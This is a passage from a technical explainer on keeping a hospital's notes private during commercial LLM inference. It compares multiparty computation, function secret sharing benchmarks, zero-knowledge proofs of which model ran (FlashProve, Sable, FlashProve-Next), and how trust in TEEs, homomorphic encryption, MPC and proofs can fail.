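To protect against malicious servers, a protocol has to check the arithmetic. In one common method, the servers hold shares of a secret key and, for every hidden value, shares of that value multiplied by the key. If the value is 7 and the key is 91, the product is 637. A server that secretly changes the 7 to an 8 would also have to raise the product by 91, but it doesn't know the key. This method doubles the number of shares. The servers also have to check the triples, by opening some at random and throwing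 those away. Another type of protocol, the garbled circuit, encrypts the whole function as a set of truth tables. The standard way to stop cheating in this type is to build at least 40 copies and inspect a random selection.

A protocol with these checks can be faster than a weaker one of a different type. De Viti and colleagues found that, on a slow connection, one protocol with protection against malicious servers compared numbers faster than a semi-honest garbled circuit because it sent much less data. No protocol can guarantee that the hospital gets its answer if half or more of the servers may be malicious, since a cheating server can always stop taking part.

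### Who would run the second server

Cryptographers can prove that one share reveals nothing, but not that two companies will keep their shares apart. Research papers tend to address that second question in a paragraph. *Pura* (2025), a face-recognition system, assigns its servers to competing cloud companies and calls collusion between them "unrealistic". *MORSE* (2024) argues that a company that gives its shares to a rival also gives it evidence of a data leak, which the rival could use to have the company penalised and take its customers. *Prism* (2021) adds that collusion is illegal and that the servers can be in different jurisdictions. *Private Queries on Public Certificate Transparency Data* (2019) is more cautious, calling the requirement for two non-colluding servers "perhaps unrealistic in many domains", but considers it suitable for its own application, where competing companies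 already run the service.

Relying on rivalry between the two companies to prevent collusion is reasonable when only one of them wants to cheat. It fails when both would benefit, because each then has evidence against the other and both have a reason to keep quiet. Rivalry also doesn't protect against a government that orders both companies to hand over their secret shares.

A commercial language model has no obvious second operator. Suppose company A runs one server and company B runs the other. Company A is company B's customer, their engineers already work together, and the hospital wants to keep its notes from both. An outside operator would be better, but it would need about as many GPUs as the first operator, since both servers take part in every step. If company A pays for those GPUs, the outside operator is its contractor. The outside operator would also hold shares of company A's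 weights, and could reconstruct the model by colluding with the first server's operator. *From Models to Services* (2026) points out that the provider has to run the protocol, so the hospital can't arrange any of this alone.

Two operators with different names may not be independent. If both rent their machines from the same company, that company can read both sets of shares from memory without either operator's help. If one operator buys the other, the new owner can combine any shares that survive in backups. Both servers may also run software from the same supplier, so a single malicious update could send both sets of shares to the same place.

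*Silent Guardians* (2026) suggests placing the servers with Amazon and Microsoft, without telling either cloud that the other is involved. This is a good idea for the paper's decision trees, because the servers running them never communicate with each other. But two clouds can hardly avoid learning about each other when their servers exchange more than a thousand rounds of messages for one prompt. Both companies are also American, so the US government could compel them to collude.

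The hospital also can't detect collusion. An operator that copies its shares and passes them on still sends the correct protocol messages at the normal speed, and the hospital still gets the right summary. The checks against malicious servers detect altered arithmetic, so they would miss the copying. The operators could also collude years later, using stored records, and would need only one addition, 613 + 394, to recover the 7. *Crypt$\epsilon$* (2019) suggests binding the operators by contract, which is sensible, but the hospital would have trouble enforcing the contract because it can't detect a breach. The paper also suggests putting one server inside a TEE, which brings back the need to trust a chip vendor.

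The promise not to collude may also have to cover whoever prepares the triples. In the example, that party knows the 3, and either server knows that the input minus 3 is 4, so the party and one server could together recover the 7. FuseFSS assumes a dealer who prepares all such material. The hospital could prepare it instead, but a 64-token prompt to LLaMA-7B requires 134 gigabytes of material. Sending that over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 18 minutes, and the servers could use it only once. The servers can also generate triples together without a dealer, but this requires additional, resource-intensive cryptography.

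Still, splitting the data does protect it. A thief, a dishonest administrator or a court with access to only one operator's data gets only random numbers. *P$^2$RAG* (2026) quotes Microsoft researchers as saying that attackers who break into the two systems separately may have no opportunity to coordinate. No computer, not even a quantum one, could recover the hospital's input from the single share 613, because that share is consistent with every possible input. Some of the faster protocols do add computational assumptions, however.

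### When the hospital is one of the parties

The hospital can act as the second operator itself, since it has no reason to collude against its own patients. Zhu and colleagues use this arrangement, with homomorphic encryption for the matrix multiplications and MPC for the non-linear functions. They report that their system runs 1.3 to 9.8 times faster, on average, than three earlier systems of the same type.

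But every message then has to cross the hospital's own internet connection. *SecDTD* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single short input to BERT-base can take more than 1,000 seconds over a wide-area network. Ma and colleagues tried two such systems, BOLT and BumbleBee, on ordinary processors. Both took about five minutes to run BERT, and BOLT transferred 58 gigabytes.

*Maverick* (2026) reduces the traffic by having the customer's computer do the non-linear steps, while the server does the matrix multiplications on hidden inputs. The hospital would then see the input and output of each multiplication, and with enough examples it could solve for the weights. The method therefore makes more sense for open-weight models than for company A's.

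### Attacks on one of the machines

MPC has a clear advantage over TEEs when an attacker controls a server. Popa explains that a protocol that accounts for a malicious party also accounts for anything that happens on that party's machine, including side-channel attacks. If company B runs one of the servers, it can attach an interposer to the memory bus, time every instruction and read all of the memory, but it will find only its own shares and the messages it was supposed to receive. The security proof doesn't have to list the possible attacks, so the notes stay secret without a patch when someone discovers a new one.

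This applies only to the parties that the protocol assumes may be corrupt. If company B controls the first server and the honest operator of the second leaks its shares through a side channel, company B can combine them with its own. A flaw common to both machines is more dangerous, since one outsider could use it to break into both. Using different hardware, software and administrators for the two servers reduces this risk but makes them more expensive to maintain.

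### Speed on language models

In 2023, *PUMA* took about five minutes to generate one token with LLaMA-7B, using three semi-honest servers. It was the first to run a model of that size under MPC, but it is now far from the state of the art.

Many of the recent gains come from GPUs and a technique called function secret sharing. The servers add a random mask to a hidden number and reveal the sum. Each server has a key, prepared in advance, that encodes a question about the hidden number, such as whether it is below zero, and corrects for the mask. It applies the key to the masked number and gets a share of the answer without sending another message.

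SIGMA, a 2024 system that uses this technique, has a separate hand-written protocol for each non-linear function. FuseFSS replaces these with a compiler that reduces every such function to at most two steps that use keys. One performs all the necessary comparisons, and the other looks up the polynomial for the range that contains the number. Ma and colleagues ran both systems on the same hardware, with one RTX PRO 6000 GPU per server.

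| Model | Tokens | SIGMA | FuseFSS | Single-use material for FuseFSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 128 | 1.61 s | 1.15 s | 13.7 GB |
| GPT-2 | 128 | 1.42 s | 1.07 s | 11.9 GB |
| GPT-Neo | 128 | 6.33 s | 5.12 s | 65.7 GB |
| LLaMA-7B | 64 | 10.9 s | 8.9 s | 134 GB |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 64 | 12.5 s | 10.6 s | 160 GB |

The improvement shrinks from 29% for BERT-base to 15% for LLaMA-3.1-8B. The smaller models' accuracy on standard tests stays within about 0.6 percentage points of their accuracy under ordinary inference.

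These times favour MPC in several ways. They are for public weights and semi-honest servers, and they exclude the time spent preparing the single-use material, which was another 6.6 seconds for LLaMA-3.1-8B. The test connection was also very fast, with communication taking only 129 milliseconds for BERT-base. Each time covers a single pass through the model, but writing a summary would need a pass, and fresh material, for every token.

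TurboFHE, the homomorphic system described earlier, took 85.3 seconds on one GPU of the same type, with a Llama model of about the same size and a prompt twice as long. MPC was much faster in elapsed time, but it used two GPUs and a shorter prompt. Adjusted for both, its advantage in computing effort is probably only about twofold, and a slow connection between the servers could erase it.

*Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) presents a protocol that is 11 to 14 times faster than SIGMA and requires no more work from the servers than ordinary inference. It tolerates malicious servers, and the customer can check the answer using information that the model's owner publishes with the weights. A customer needs 179 megabytes of local storage to use Llama 2-70B this way, compared with 140 gigabytes to run the model locally. For open-weight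 models, the protocol removes much of the objection that MPC is too slow. It doesn't help company A, which wants to keep its weights secret, and the hospital still has to find two operators that won't collude.

Network traffic has been a major obstacle to malicious security with more than two parties. In earlier systems, the traffic for non-linear functions grows with the square of the number of parties. In *SMASH*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reduce this to linear growth. They report running times up to 18.9 times shorter than those of existing frameworks such as MP-SPDZ and MD-ML, and up to 103 times less communication. These are best cases, measured against frameworks that scale poorly to large models, so they don't show that maliciously secure inference is now fast. But linear growth makes it more practical to add operators, and in a protocol that needs only one honest party, each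 additional independent operator makes collusion harder.

Some systems are faster because they protect secrets less strongly. For example, some shuffle the numbers inside the model and then reveal them to a server. *Hidden No More* describes an attack that defeats several defences of this kind, including shuffling and added noise. Popa looked into a few companies that claimed to run complex database queries and machine-learning training efficiently under MPC, and found that they decrypted part of the data or did part of the processing in the clear.

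### Where MPC is in use

Companies and governments use MPC mostly for small, fixed calculations. Popa's examples include measuring advertising, matching buyers and sellers of securities at J.P. Morgan, and protecting cryptocurrency wallets. Coinbase's version divides the work between its own server and the customer's device, so a thief who compromises only the device can't take the money. The question of collusion is also much simpler because the customer is one of the parties.

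During the Covid pandemic, Apple and Google used MPC to collect statistics from their exposure-notification apps. The Internet Security Research Group, a non-profit organisation, and the US National Institutes of Health ran the servers that computed the totals. A promise not to collude is more convincing from those two organisations than from a model company and its cloud provider. The computation was also very simple. The servers checked that each phone's data had the right format and fell within certain limits, then added the numbers up, an operation to which secret sharing adds almost no overhead.

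More general systems have run much more slowly. Over four and a half years, the US company Galois used military research funding to develop Jana, a database that let users run queries on data that stayed hidden. Its developers found that complicated queries on realistic data ran up to 10,000 times slower than the same queries without protection. Government agencies still used Jana in prototypes for sharing data with each other.

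## Zero-knowledge proofs and what they leave exposed

Homomorphic encryption and many of the faster MPC protocols keep the hospital's notes secret but don't show which model processed them. With a zero-knowledge proof, Company A reads the notes itself and returns the summary with a proof that one particular set of weights produced it. For years, such proofs took far too long for commercial-size models. In November 2026, Anthropic published FlashProve, a system that handles a model with 400 billion weights at about 110 tokens per second on one H100.

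### Committing to the weights

Company A first has to tie itself to one model. It divides the weights into blocks and computes a hash of each. It then hashes the results in pairs, and those results in pairs, until a single value remains. With four blocks, this value is

root = H( H(H(*w*₁), H(*w*₂)), H(H(*w*₃), H(*w*₄)) )

Changing any weight changes the root, so company A cannot publish the root and later pretend it meant a different model. To show somebody block *w*₃, company A supplies that block, H(*w*₄), and the combined hash of the first two blocks, which are enough to recompute the root. Cryptographers call this structure a Merkle tree. Company A can also mix random numbers into the blocks so nobody can guess a block and test the guess against its hash.

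For each request, company A then proves a statement about its computation. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes it as

*y* = *F*(*W*, *x*, *r*)

where *x* is the prompt, *y* is the reply, *W* is the set of weights behind the commitment, *F* is the procedure for running the model, and *r* is a random seed that the provider did not choose. If the statement is true, an honest company A should be able to produce a proof that passes, a property called completeness. Soundness means that a dishonest company A cannot get a false statement accepted, except with negligible probability.

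The zero-knowledge property hides *W* from the hospital, but it doesn't hide the notes from company A.

### Freivalds' check

The Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds showed in the 1970s how to check a matrix multiplication without repeating it. Matrix multiplication makes up most of a language model's computation, so the hospital can check most of the computation without redoing it.

Suppose the two matrices are *A* = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and *B* = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], and the prover says that their product is *C* = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]. The verifier picks a random vector, say (1, 2), and multiplies it by *B*, then multiplies the result by *A*:

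*B* × (1, 2) = (5 + 12, 7 + 16) = (17, 23)

*A* × (17, 23) = (17 + 46, 51 + 92) = (63, 143)

If *C* is correct, multiplying it by the same vector must give the same answer:

*C* × (1, 2) = (19 + 44, 43 + 100) = (63, 143)

If the prover had changed the 50 to 51, the last line would have given (63, 145) and exposed the error.

For large matrices, the check takes far less computation than the multiplication itself. Multiplying two square matrices with *n* rows takes about *n*³ multiplications by the usual method, while the check takes 3*n*². For *n* = 4,096, that is about 69 billion multiplications compared with 50 million.

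The check can miss an error, but rarely. It would miss the change from 50 to 51 only if the second number in the random vector were 0. If the verifier picks each number from 1,000 possibilities, the chance of that is one in 1,000. Repeating the check with a second random vector reduces the chance to one in a million.

However, the prover must commit to its answer before it learns the vector. If it expected (1, 2), it could change 43 to 45 and 50 to 49, and the bottom row would still give 45 + 98 = 143.

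In practice, the hospital doesn't want to stay online to supply random numbers. Both sides instead compute them by hashing everything the prover has sent so far, a method called the Fiat–Shamir transform. But a dishonest prover can then make a small change to its false answer, recompute the hash, and try again until the answer passes. A one-in-a-million chance of passing would be too high, because a prover with a GPU can make millions of attempts. Solberg calculates an error probability of 2^−103 for Sable, or about one in 10^31.

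Freivalds' check is not itself zero-knowledge, because the verifier needs to see both matrices and their product. In a language model, one of those matrices usually holds company A's weights.

### From one product to a whole model

The hospital can use a related method, called the sumcheck protocol, to check a product of matrices it cannot see. Checking sums is enough because every entry in a matrix product is a sum of smaller products.

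Suppose company A has committed to a table of four numbers, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and says that they add up to 10. It labels their positions (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The formula *f*(*x*, *y*) = 1 + 2*x* + *y* gives the right number at each position. The check then goes as follows:

1. Company A adds *f*(*x*, 0) and *f*(*x*, 1) and sends the result, 3 + 4*x*. The hospital checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 3 and 7, add up to 10. It then picks a random *x*, say 5, where the formula gives 23.
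2. Company A sends *f*(5, *y*), which is 11 + *y*. The hospital checks that 11 and 12 add up to 23, then picks a random *y*, say 7, where the formula gives 18.
3. Company A uses its commitment to show that *f*(5, 7) really is 18.

Each round halves the size of the problem, so a table of a million numbers takes about 20 rounds. If company A had claimed a total of 11, it would have had to send a wrong formula in the first round. Two different straight lines meet at no more than one point, so the wrong formula would almost certainly give a wrong value at a random *x*. That error would carry through to the last step, where checking against the commitment would reveal it.

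The last step reveals some information, because the 18 depends on all four numbers in the table and so gives the hospital an equation about them. Enough of these equations would reveal the table. Solberg estimates that a proof of this kind would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 uses of the same commitment. Zero-knowledge systems prevent this by masking such values with random numbers.

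Softmax and other non-linear functions need a different method. The designer publishes a table of permitted inputs and outputs, and the prover shows that every pair it used appears there. The arithmetic in these proofs also wraps around at a large prime number, which the designer has to guard against. If it wrapped around at 1,000, a prover could pass off 1,035 as the product of 7 and 5. Sable's arithmetic wraps around at about two billion, and a softmax total over a long text can reach one billion, so Solberg has to prove limits on every intermediate value.

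All this makes proving much slower than running the model. The prover has to commit to the intermediate values as well as the weights. Solberg counts about 600 billion committed values and 700 billion table lookups for a model with 32 billion weights processing one text of 16,384 tokens.

### What the hospital has to believe

A proof removes the need to trust company A to be honest about the computation, but it still rests on mathematical assumptions. FlashProve and Sable rely on hash functions, so the hospital has to believe that nobody can find two sets of weights with the same root, and that the hashes behave enough like random numbers that the prover can't steer them. zkLLM, an earlier system from 2024, relies on problems in elliptic-curve groups being hard to solve, but a large quantum computer could solve them. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports that Anthropic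 expects its hash-based design to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic's lattice results from later that month don't affect that design.

The hospital also has less to fear from future attacks than it would with homomorphic encryption, where someone who breaks the encryption in 2045 can read notes from 2026. An attacker who breaks a proof system in 2045 can forge new proofs, perhaps with old dates, but cannot change which model the hospital verified in 2026.

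Some proof systems need a trusted setup, in which somebody uses a secret number to generate the system's public parameters and then deletes it. Anyone who kept the number could prove false statements without being detected. Systems that use only hashes don't need a trusted setup. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) also presents a design without one.

The program that checks the proof must also be correct, since a flawed verifier could accept false claims. This is a serious concern for FlashProve because Claude, Anthropic's model, helped build it. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Claude's design choices can be hard to audit, so the team wrote the main security guarantees as computer-checkable proofs in the language Lean. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype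 for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes two verifiers. One is a slow Lean program that provably accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The other is a faster C++ program for everyday use, which agreed with the Lean program on every test proof.

The theorem doesn't fully cover the software. The system exists as a technical paper, a protocol in Lean and running code, and Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that all three match. Someone also has to read the Lean statements and confirm that they express the intended guarantee. The program that produces the proofs has not been formally verified at all. The verifier should reject any false proof caused by a bug in that program, but the bug could still leak company A's weights.

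Finally, the hospital needs evidence beyond the proof itself to show that the commitment belongs to the right model. For an open-weight model, this is easy to check with Sable, because anyone can download the weights and recompute the root. For a closed model, the hospital could rely on an outside evaluator who tested a model and received proofs with the same commitment. The hospital would then know it was getting the model the evaluator tested, but would have to trust the evaluator's opinion of it.

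### FlashProve's speed

The first proof systems for neural networks handled small image classifiers. By 2024, zkLLM could prove a single run of a language model with up to 13 billion weights in under fifteen minutes.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) attributes FlashProve to researchers at the company and several partners, including the Swiss university EPFL, MIT and the proof-technology company StarkWare. The researchers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta with about 400 billion weights. Maverick is a mixture of experts, so each token passes through only about 17 billion of those weights. The prover's work grows with this smaller number, which helps explain how one GPU can handle such a large model.

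FlashProve also lets the provider generate the reply in the usual way. The prover later processes the finished text all at once rather than token by token, just as a model processes a prompt during prefill. The prover copies the weights onto the GPU in pieces, so a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory is enough, though the server also needs about 290 gigabytes of ordinary memory.

| Measurement | FlashProve on one H100 |
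|---|---|
| Preparing the commitment | About 39 minutes, once per 16 million requests |
| Proving speed, 24 requests at a time | 111 tokens per second |
| Proving speed, one request at a time | 17 tokens per second |
| Size of a proof | 18.78 MB |
| Checking a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |
| GPU time compared with ordinary inference | About 72 times, or 94 times at the highest load tested |

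The hospital could check a proof on an ordinary computer without a GPU. It would have to download about 6.5 megabytes for the commitment and another 18.78 megabytes for each proof. The proof would arrive well after the summary, because producing it takes about one minute for a single full-length request and nearly four minutes for a batch of 24 requests.

Constantin reports that the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve's batches are more than 5,000 times faster per token, though some of the speedup may come from different hardware.

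The overhead is still too high for routine use, because a provider that proved every reply would need dozens of GPUs generating proofs for each GPU running the model. *FlashProve-Next*, by an independent researcher with no connection to Anthropic, specifies that this comparison is with prefill. The ratio may be somewhat better for long replies, since writing a token usually takes more GPU time than reading one. According to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту*, neither Anthropic nor any other lab plans to deploy FlashProve.

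### What a FlashProve proof covers

FlashProve limits each request to 1,024 tokens, or about 800 words. A long patient history wouldn't fit.

Within that limit, Solberg explains that the default proof checks only one token, the one that the model ranks highest after the text in the window. It doesn't show that the model wrote the whole reply. The speed of 110 tokens per second counts all the text that the prover processes, most of which the proof takes as given. To check every token of a 130-token summary in this way, the hospital would need 130 proofs, which would take about 20 minutes to produce and total 2.4 gigabytes. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard than whether the model ranked it highest.

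Always taking the highest-ranked token is called greedy decoding. Many AI services instead choose at random among the likely tokens, and FlashProve does not check that choice. It also accepts a shortened reply. If the last line of the summary warned of a penicillin allergy and company A left it out, the rest would still pass as valid.

Integer arithmetic is a harder limitation to remove. Ordinary models use floating-point numbers, which the hardware rounds after each step, so the result can depend on the order of the steps. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A GPU may change the order depending on how many other customers' requests it is handling, and a tiny difference can change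 a token and everything after it.

A proof needs a function that always gives the same result for the same input, so FlashProve and Sable replace the model with a version that uses integers. In FlashProve's tests on two sets of text, the integer version's highest-ranked token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. Sable's differed at 13.7% of positions on one model. A different token is not necessarily worse, and on two other models Sable's integer versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

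Company A would therefore have to serve the integer version to everyone who wanted proofs. If it served the ordinary version, it would sometimes be unable to prove a reply it had computed honestly, and the hospital couldn't tell that failure from cheating.

### Sable

Sable, by Tomer Solberg of MoonMath.ai, has a proof that covers the whole reply, including the random choice of tokens and the rule for when to stop, so a shortened summary would fail. The customer supplies part of the random seed, so the provider can't try many seeds and pick the reply it likes. Sable handles texts of up to 16,384 tokens. On one RTX PRO 6000, it proved a 4,096-token text for Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds, for 6.4 cents at public GPU prices. Solberg found it 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per weight and token.

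Proving with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. This ratio is lower than FlashProve's, but the two aren't directly comparable because they use different baselines. Solberg compared proving time with Sable's own software for the integer model, while Anthropic used vLLM, a popular program for serving ordinary models quickly. Measured by proving time per token per active weight, the two systems are about equally fast on Sable's 32-billion-weight models. FlashProve is 6 to 11 times faster when both prove a mixture of experts.

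However, Sable isn't zero-knowledge, so a determined customer could eventually work out company A's weights from the proofs. The system therefore suits open-weight models or an auditor whom the provider trusts. Its proofs are also large, at 106 to 477 mebibytes. Solberg plans to shrink them by wrapping each one in a second proof, which would show that the first passed. This second layer could also hide the weights, but only parts of it exist.

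Each FlashProve batch uses up some of the randomness that hides the weights, so one commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches. At 24 requests per batch, company A needs a new commitment after about 16.5 million requests. Replacing it is a minor burden, but customers then need evidence that the new commitment is for the same model.

### Checking only part of the work

A provider could save GPU time by proving only a random selection of replies. If the hospital asked for proof of one reply in 100, choosing which ones only after receiving them, the proofs would take less GPU time on average than the model itself. A company that secretly used a cheaper model for everyone would soon fail a check. But if someone tampered with a single patient's summary, the hospital would have only a 1% chance of checking it.

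*FlashProve-Next* applies the same idea inside each reply. The provider runs its ordinary floating-point model and records the intermediate results. A background program commits to the record and proves that randomly selected pieces of the computation are correct to within normal rounding error. Each piece is checked from its own recorded input, so rounding differences don't accumulate from layer to layer. The commitment also covers hidden instructions the provider adds to the prompt.

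The number of samples depends on how much bad work the customer will tolerate. If a share σ of the computation is bad, one random sample misses it with probability 1 − σ, and *k* samples all miss it with probability

(1 − σ)^*k*

The threshold σ is one half by default, so the chance that 105 samples all miss is 2^−105. Even a provider that made 2^64 attempts would have less than a 2^−40 chance of success, or about one in a trillion. The system takes 105 samples from each of three groups, 315 in all. Lowering σ to one tenth would raise the total to 2,073 samples and require about 6.6 times as much proving work.

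The proof guarantees nothing below the threshold. At the default setting, company A could skip almost half of the computation in each group, or replace almost half of the tokens, in every reply. The paper defends this by arguing that the cheating most likely to save money affects nearly everything. For example, sending a request to a cheaper model makes every piece wrong. The argument is reasonable if the provider wants to save money, but it doesn't cover someone who wants to change one number in a dosage.

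The check also misses some shortcuts that save a lot of computation. In the paper's example, a provider runs the first 6 of 80 layers correctly, then replaces the results for earlier text with zeros. This could save about 70% of the work of processing the prompt, while only about 4% of the computation would count as bad. The paper excludes this trick as exotic because it exists only to fool the checks, and its effect on the quality of replies is unknown. That is a weak reason because the paper also assumes a fully malicious provider, who would need to write the software only once.

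The strongest argument for checking the real floating-point computation, rather than an integer version of it, is that failed proofs could leak information about the model. If an honest provider's ordinary model sometimes disagrees with the integer version, whether a proof succeeds depends on hidden numbers inside the model, and the pattern of failures over many requests could reveal something about them. *FlashProve-Next* avoids this by using rounding limits that honest computation should always meet, and reports no false rejections in tests on nearly four million pieces of computation from five models.

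It is slow so far. The newest version took 450 seconds of GPU time to produce a proof for Qwen3-0.6B, a model with only 0.6 billion weights. The argument that this version is zero-knowledge is also unfinished. One type of proof took 1.49 seconds for a 30-billion-weight model, but it made the sampled weights public.

| | FlashProve | Sable | *FlashProve-Next* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Integer version of the model | Integer version of the model | The provider's own floating point |
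| What the proof checks | By default, one token after a window of up to 1,024 | The whole reply, including sampling and stopping | Random samples of the computation and the tokens |
| Bad work that always passes | None within the statement it proves | None within the statement it proves | Up to just under half, by default |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No | By design, but the argument for the newest version is unfinished |
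| Size of a proof | 18.78 MB | 106 to 477 MiB | 8 MiB for Qwen3-0.6B |

*TOPLOC* replaces cryptographic proofs with small fingerprints of the model's internal calculations, recorded while it runs. Another provider can check these fingerprints with much less computation than the original run required. But the checker needs its own copy of the model and can establish only that the numbers roughly match. The method works well for open-weight models that several companies offer, but not for company A's closed model.

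### The provider still reads the notes

All these proofs still require company A to run the model on readable notes.

Proofs have become much faster than encrypted inference because the prover can read the numbers it works with. On an H100, FlashProve uses less than a hundredth of the GPU time per token and active weight of TurboFHE, the homomorphic system described earlier. We can therefore learn little from this comparison about how much extra computation privacy requires.

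A proof can therefore replace only part of a TEE's attestation. It can show which model ran, using mathematics instead of the chip vendor's signature, but it can't show the hospital that the operator was kept out. The uses that Anthropic suggests for FlashProve, as Razzaq lists them, all depend on showing which model ran. They include detecting tampered servers and letting regulators confirm that a company runs only approved models.

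A proof doesn't show where the computation took place. *FlashProve-Next* states that its proof shows that the prover has a valid record of the computation, whichever GPU did the work. Company A could send the notes to a cheap data centre abroad, keep a copy for training, and still return a valid proof.

Proofs can slightly increase the exposure. FlashProve works on finished replies in batches, so company A has to keep the notes until the prover has finished, or receive them again. If the hospital asks an outside auditor to check a proof, the auditor needs the prompt and the reply to know what the proof is about. The hospital can avoid sharing them with an auditor by checking the proof on its own computer, which takes about 20 seconds.

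## How the two kinds of trust fail

The hospital can ask the same five questions whether it relies on a chip vendor's honesty or on the difficulty of a lattice problem: what has to be true, who could make it false, whether anyone would notice, whether anyone could repair it, and whether a failure years from now would expose the notes the hospital sends today.

| Technique | What must be true | Who can make it false | Would anyone notice? | Can anyone repair it? | Does a later break expose old notes? |
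|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE | The chips are sound, the vendors' keys are safe and nobody has tampered with the server | A vendor, a government, company B or an intruder | Often not, since forged reports look valid | Firmware flaws, yes; weak memory encryption, only in new chips | Mostly no, if both sides deleted the session keys |
| HE | Ring-LWE is hard and the secret key stays with the hospital | Whoever finds a good enough algorithm or steals the key | Only if the finder publishes it or the hospital detects the theft | For new notes only | Yes, if anyone kept the ciphertexts |
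| MPC, two servers | The operators do not pool their shares | Both operators, or anyone with power over both | No | For new notes only | Yes, if both operators kept their shares |
| ZK proof | Nobody can forge a proof, and the checking program is correct | Whoever finds a flaw in the mathematics or the software | Not from the proof itself | Yes, and company A can prove old replies again if it kept the records | No, but company A could read them from the start |

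Most of these assumptions fail through someone's actions, such as copying a key, fitting an interposer or sending shares to a rival. A hardness assumption fails when a mathematician or an AI model discovers that a problem, such as a lattice problem, was always easy. Bribes and court orders can't make the problem easy, but the discovery applies to every ciphertext that depended on it being hard.

Whoever discovers a flaw may also keep it secret. On 2 December 2026, three US agencies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The next day, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and separate from Anthropic's lattice results, but would not name the algorithms. The centre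 had learned of the discovery through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). A hospital that follows the published research could therefore be relying on a system that a few governments and companies already know to be weak. With hardware, company B could likewise have known about the Fabricked flaw for months before its customers did.

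### Whether a later break exposes old notes

Homomorphic encryption does worst on this question. To exploit a future attack on Ring-LWE, company B only has to keep the ciphertexts. The US National Security Agency says adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later, as Matishak and Martin report. The hospital can prevent later theft of its secret key by deleting it after each job, but deletion doesn't help against an algorithm that recovers the key from the ciphertexts. Switching to a stronger scheme protects only the notes the hospital sends after the switch.

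With MPC, the two operators could still pool stored shares years later. If either operator deletes its shares, simple secret sharing keeps the notes safe even from future algorithms, but the hospital cannot verify the deletion. The hospital also has to send the shares over the internet, usually under ordinary encryption. If that encryption later failed, an eavesdropper who had recorded both connections could add the shares together and recover the notes, even if both operators had been honest.

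A stolen attestation key can't decrypt old notes, because it only signs reports. If the hospital and the TEE delete the session key that encrypted their connection, a thief who takes the attestation key a year later can impersonate a TEE to new customers but can't read the old session. Similarly, an attacker who copies a TEE's memory in June gets only what is there at the time, and the notes from March are usually gone.

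Company A's weights are more exposed because they stay encrypted on company B's disks for months, and an attacker could get the key with one forged report. Ethereum IPTF, a privacy task force at the foundation that supports the Ethereum blockchain, advises against TEEs when secrets must stay safe for longer than the hardware is secure.

TEEs also rely on mathematics. Ethereum IPTF points out that vendors sign attestations using elliptic-curve methods, and a large quantum computer could forge those signatures. The session key also comes from a mathematical procedure, so an eavesdropper could record the hospital's connection and decrypt it if that procedure is later broken, just as with homomorphic encryption. Replacements meant to resist quantum computers are already common. According to Martin, the British agency's technology chief said they protect about 70% of the country's internet traffic.

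For a psychiatric history that must stay secret for forty years, a TEE with short-lived keys and a quantum-resistant connection could be safer than homomorphic encryption, because an attacker would have to compromise the TEE while it held the notes but could spend decades trying to break the homomorphic encryption. This assumes that nobody was attacking the TEE at that time, which is a big assumption because company B has the machine in its building.

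When a proof system is broken, the main risk is future harm. On 6 December 2026, the Ethereum Foundation warned that today's computers could attack a cryptographic system behind privacy apps such as Tornado Cash, which uses zero-knowledge proofs to hide the origin of cryptocurrency payments. *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026) reports that the foundation urged users to withdraw their money. Withdrawing could protect them because the money was at risk only while it stayed in the system. If encryption is broken, however, a hospital can't take back a ciphertext that company B has already copied.

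If the masking that hides company A's weights turned out to be faulty, anyone who had saved enough old proofs might be able to work out some of the weights.

### Conditions that must all hold

A TEE protects the notes only if several things are true at once. Suppose that, in any given year, there is a 1% chance that somebody misuses a vendor's keys, a 5% chance that an attacker finds an unpatched way into the chip through software, and a 2% chance that somebody tampers with the server. These figures are made up for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones. If the three risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them materialises is

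1 − (0.99 × 0.95 × 0.98) = 0.078

or about 7.8%. Removing the vendor risk completely would only reduce this to 6.9%, because most of the danger comes from the software flaw.

The hospital could split its notes between two such systems, so that an attacker has to break both. If the systems fail independently, the chance of losing the notes is 0.078 × 0.078, or about 0.6%. This is a large improvement, but it depends heavily on the failures being independent.

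If both systems use the same processor design, a single software flaw can open both. Treat the 5% risk as common to the two machines and the other risks, which come to about 3% per machine, as separate. The chance that both fail is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.03² = 0.051

so the second machine has reduced the risk from 7.8% only to 5.1%.

Full independence is unlikely in practice. Ethereum IPTF warns that one hardware or firmware flaw can affect every deployment at once. Buying from two vendors helps, but Intel and AMD both gave up freshness protection in their server memory, and the TEE.fail attack worked against both. Both companies are also subject to the same government.

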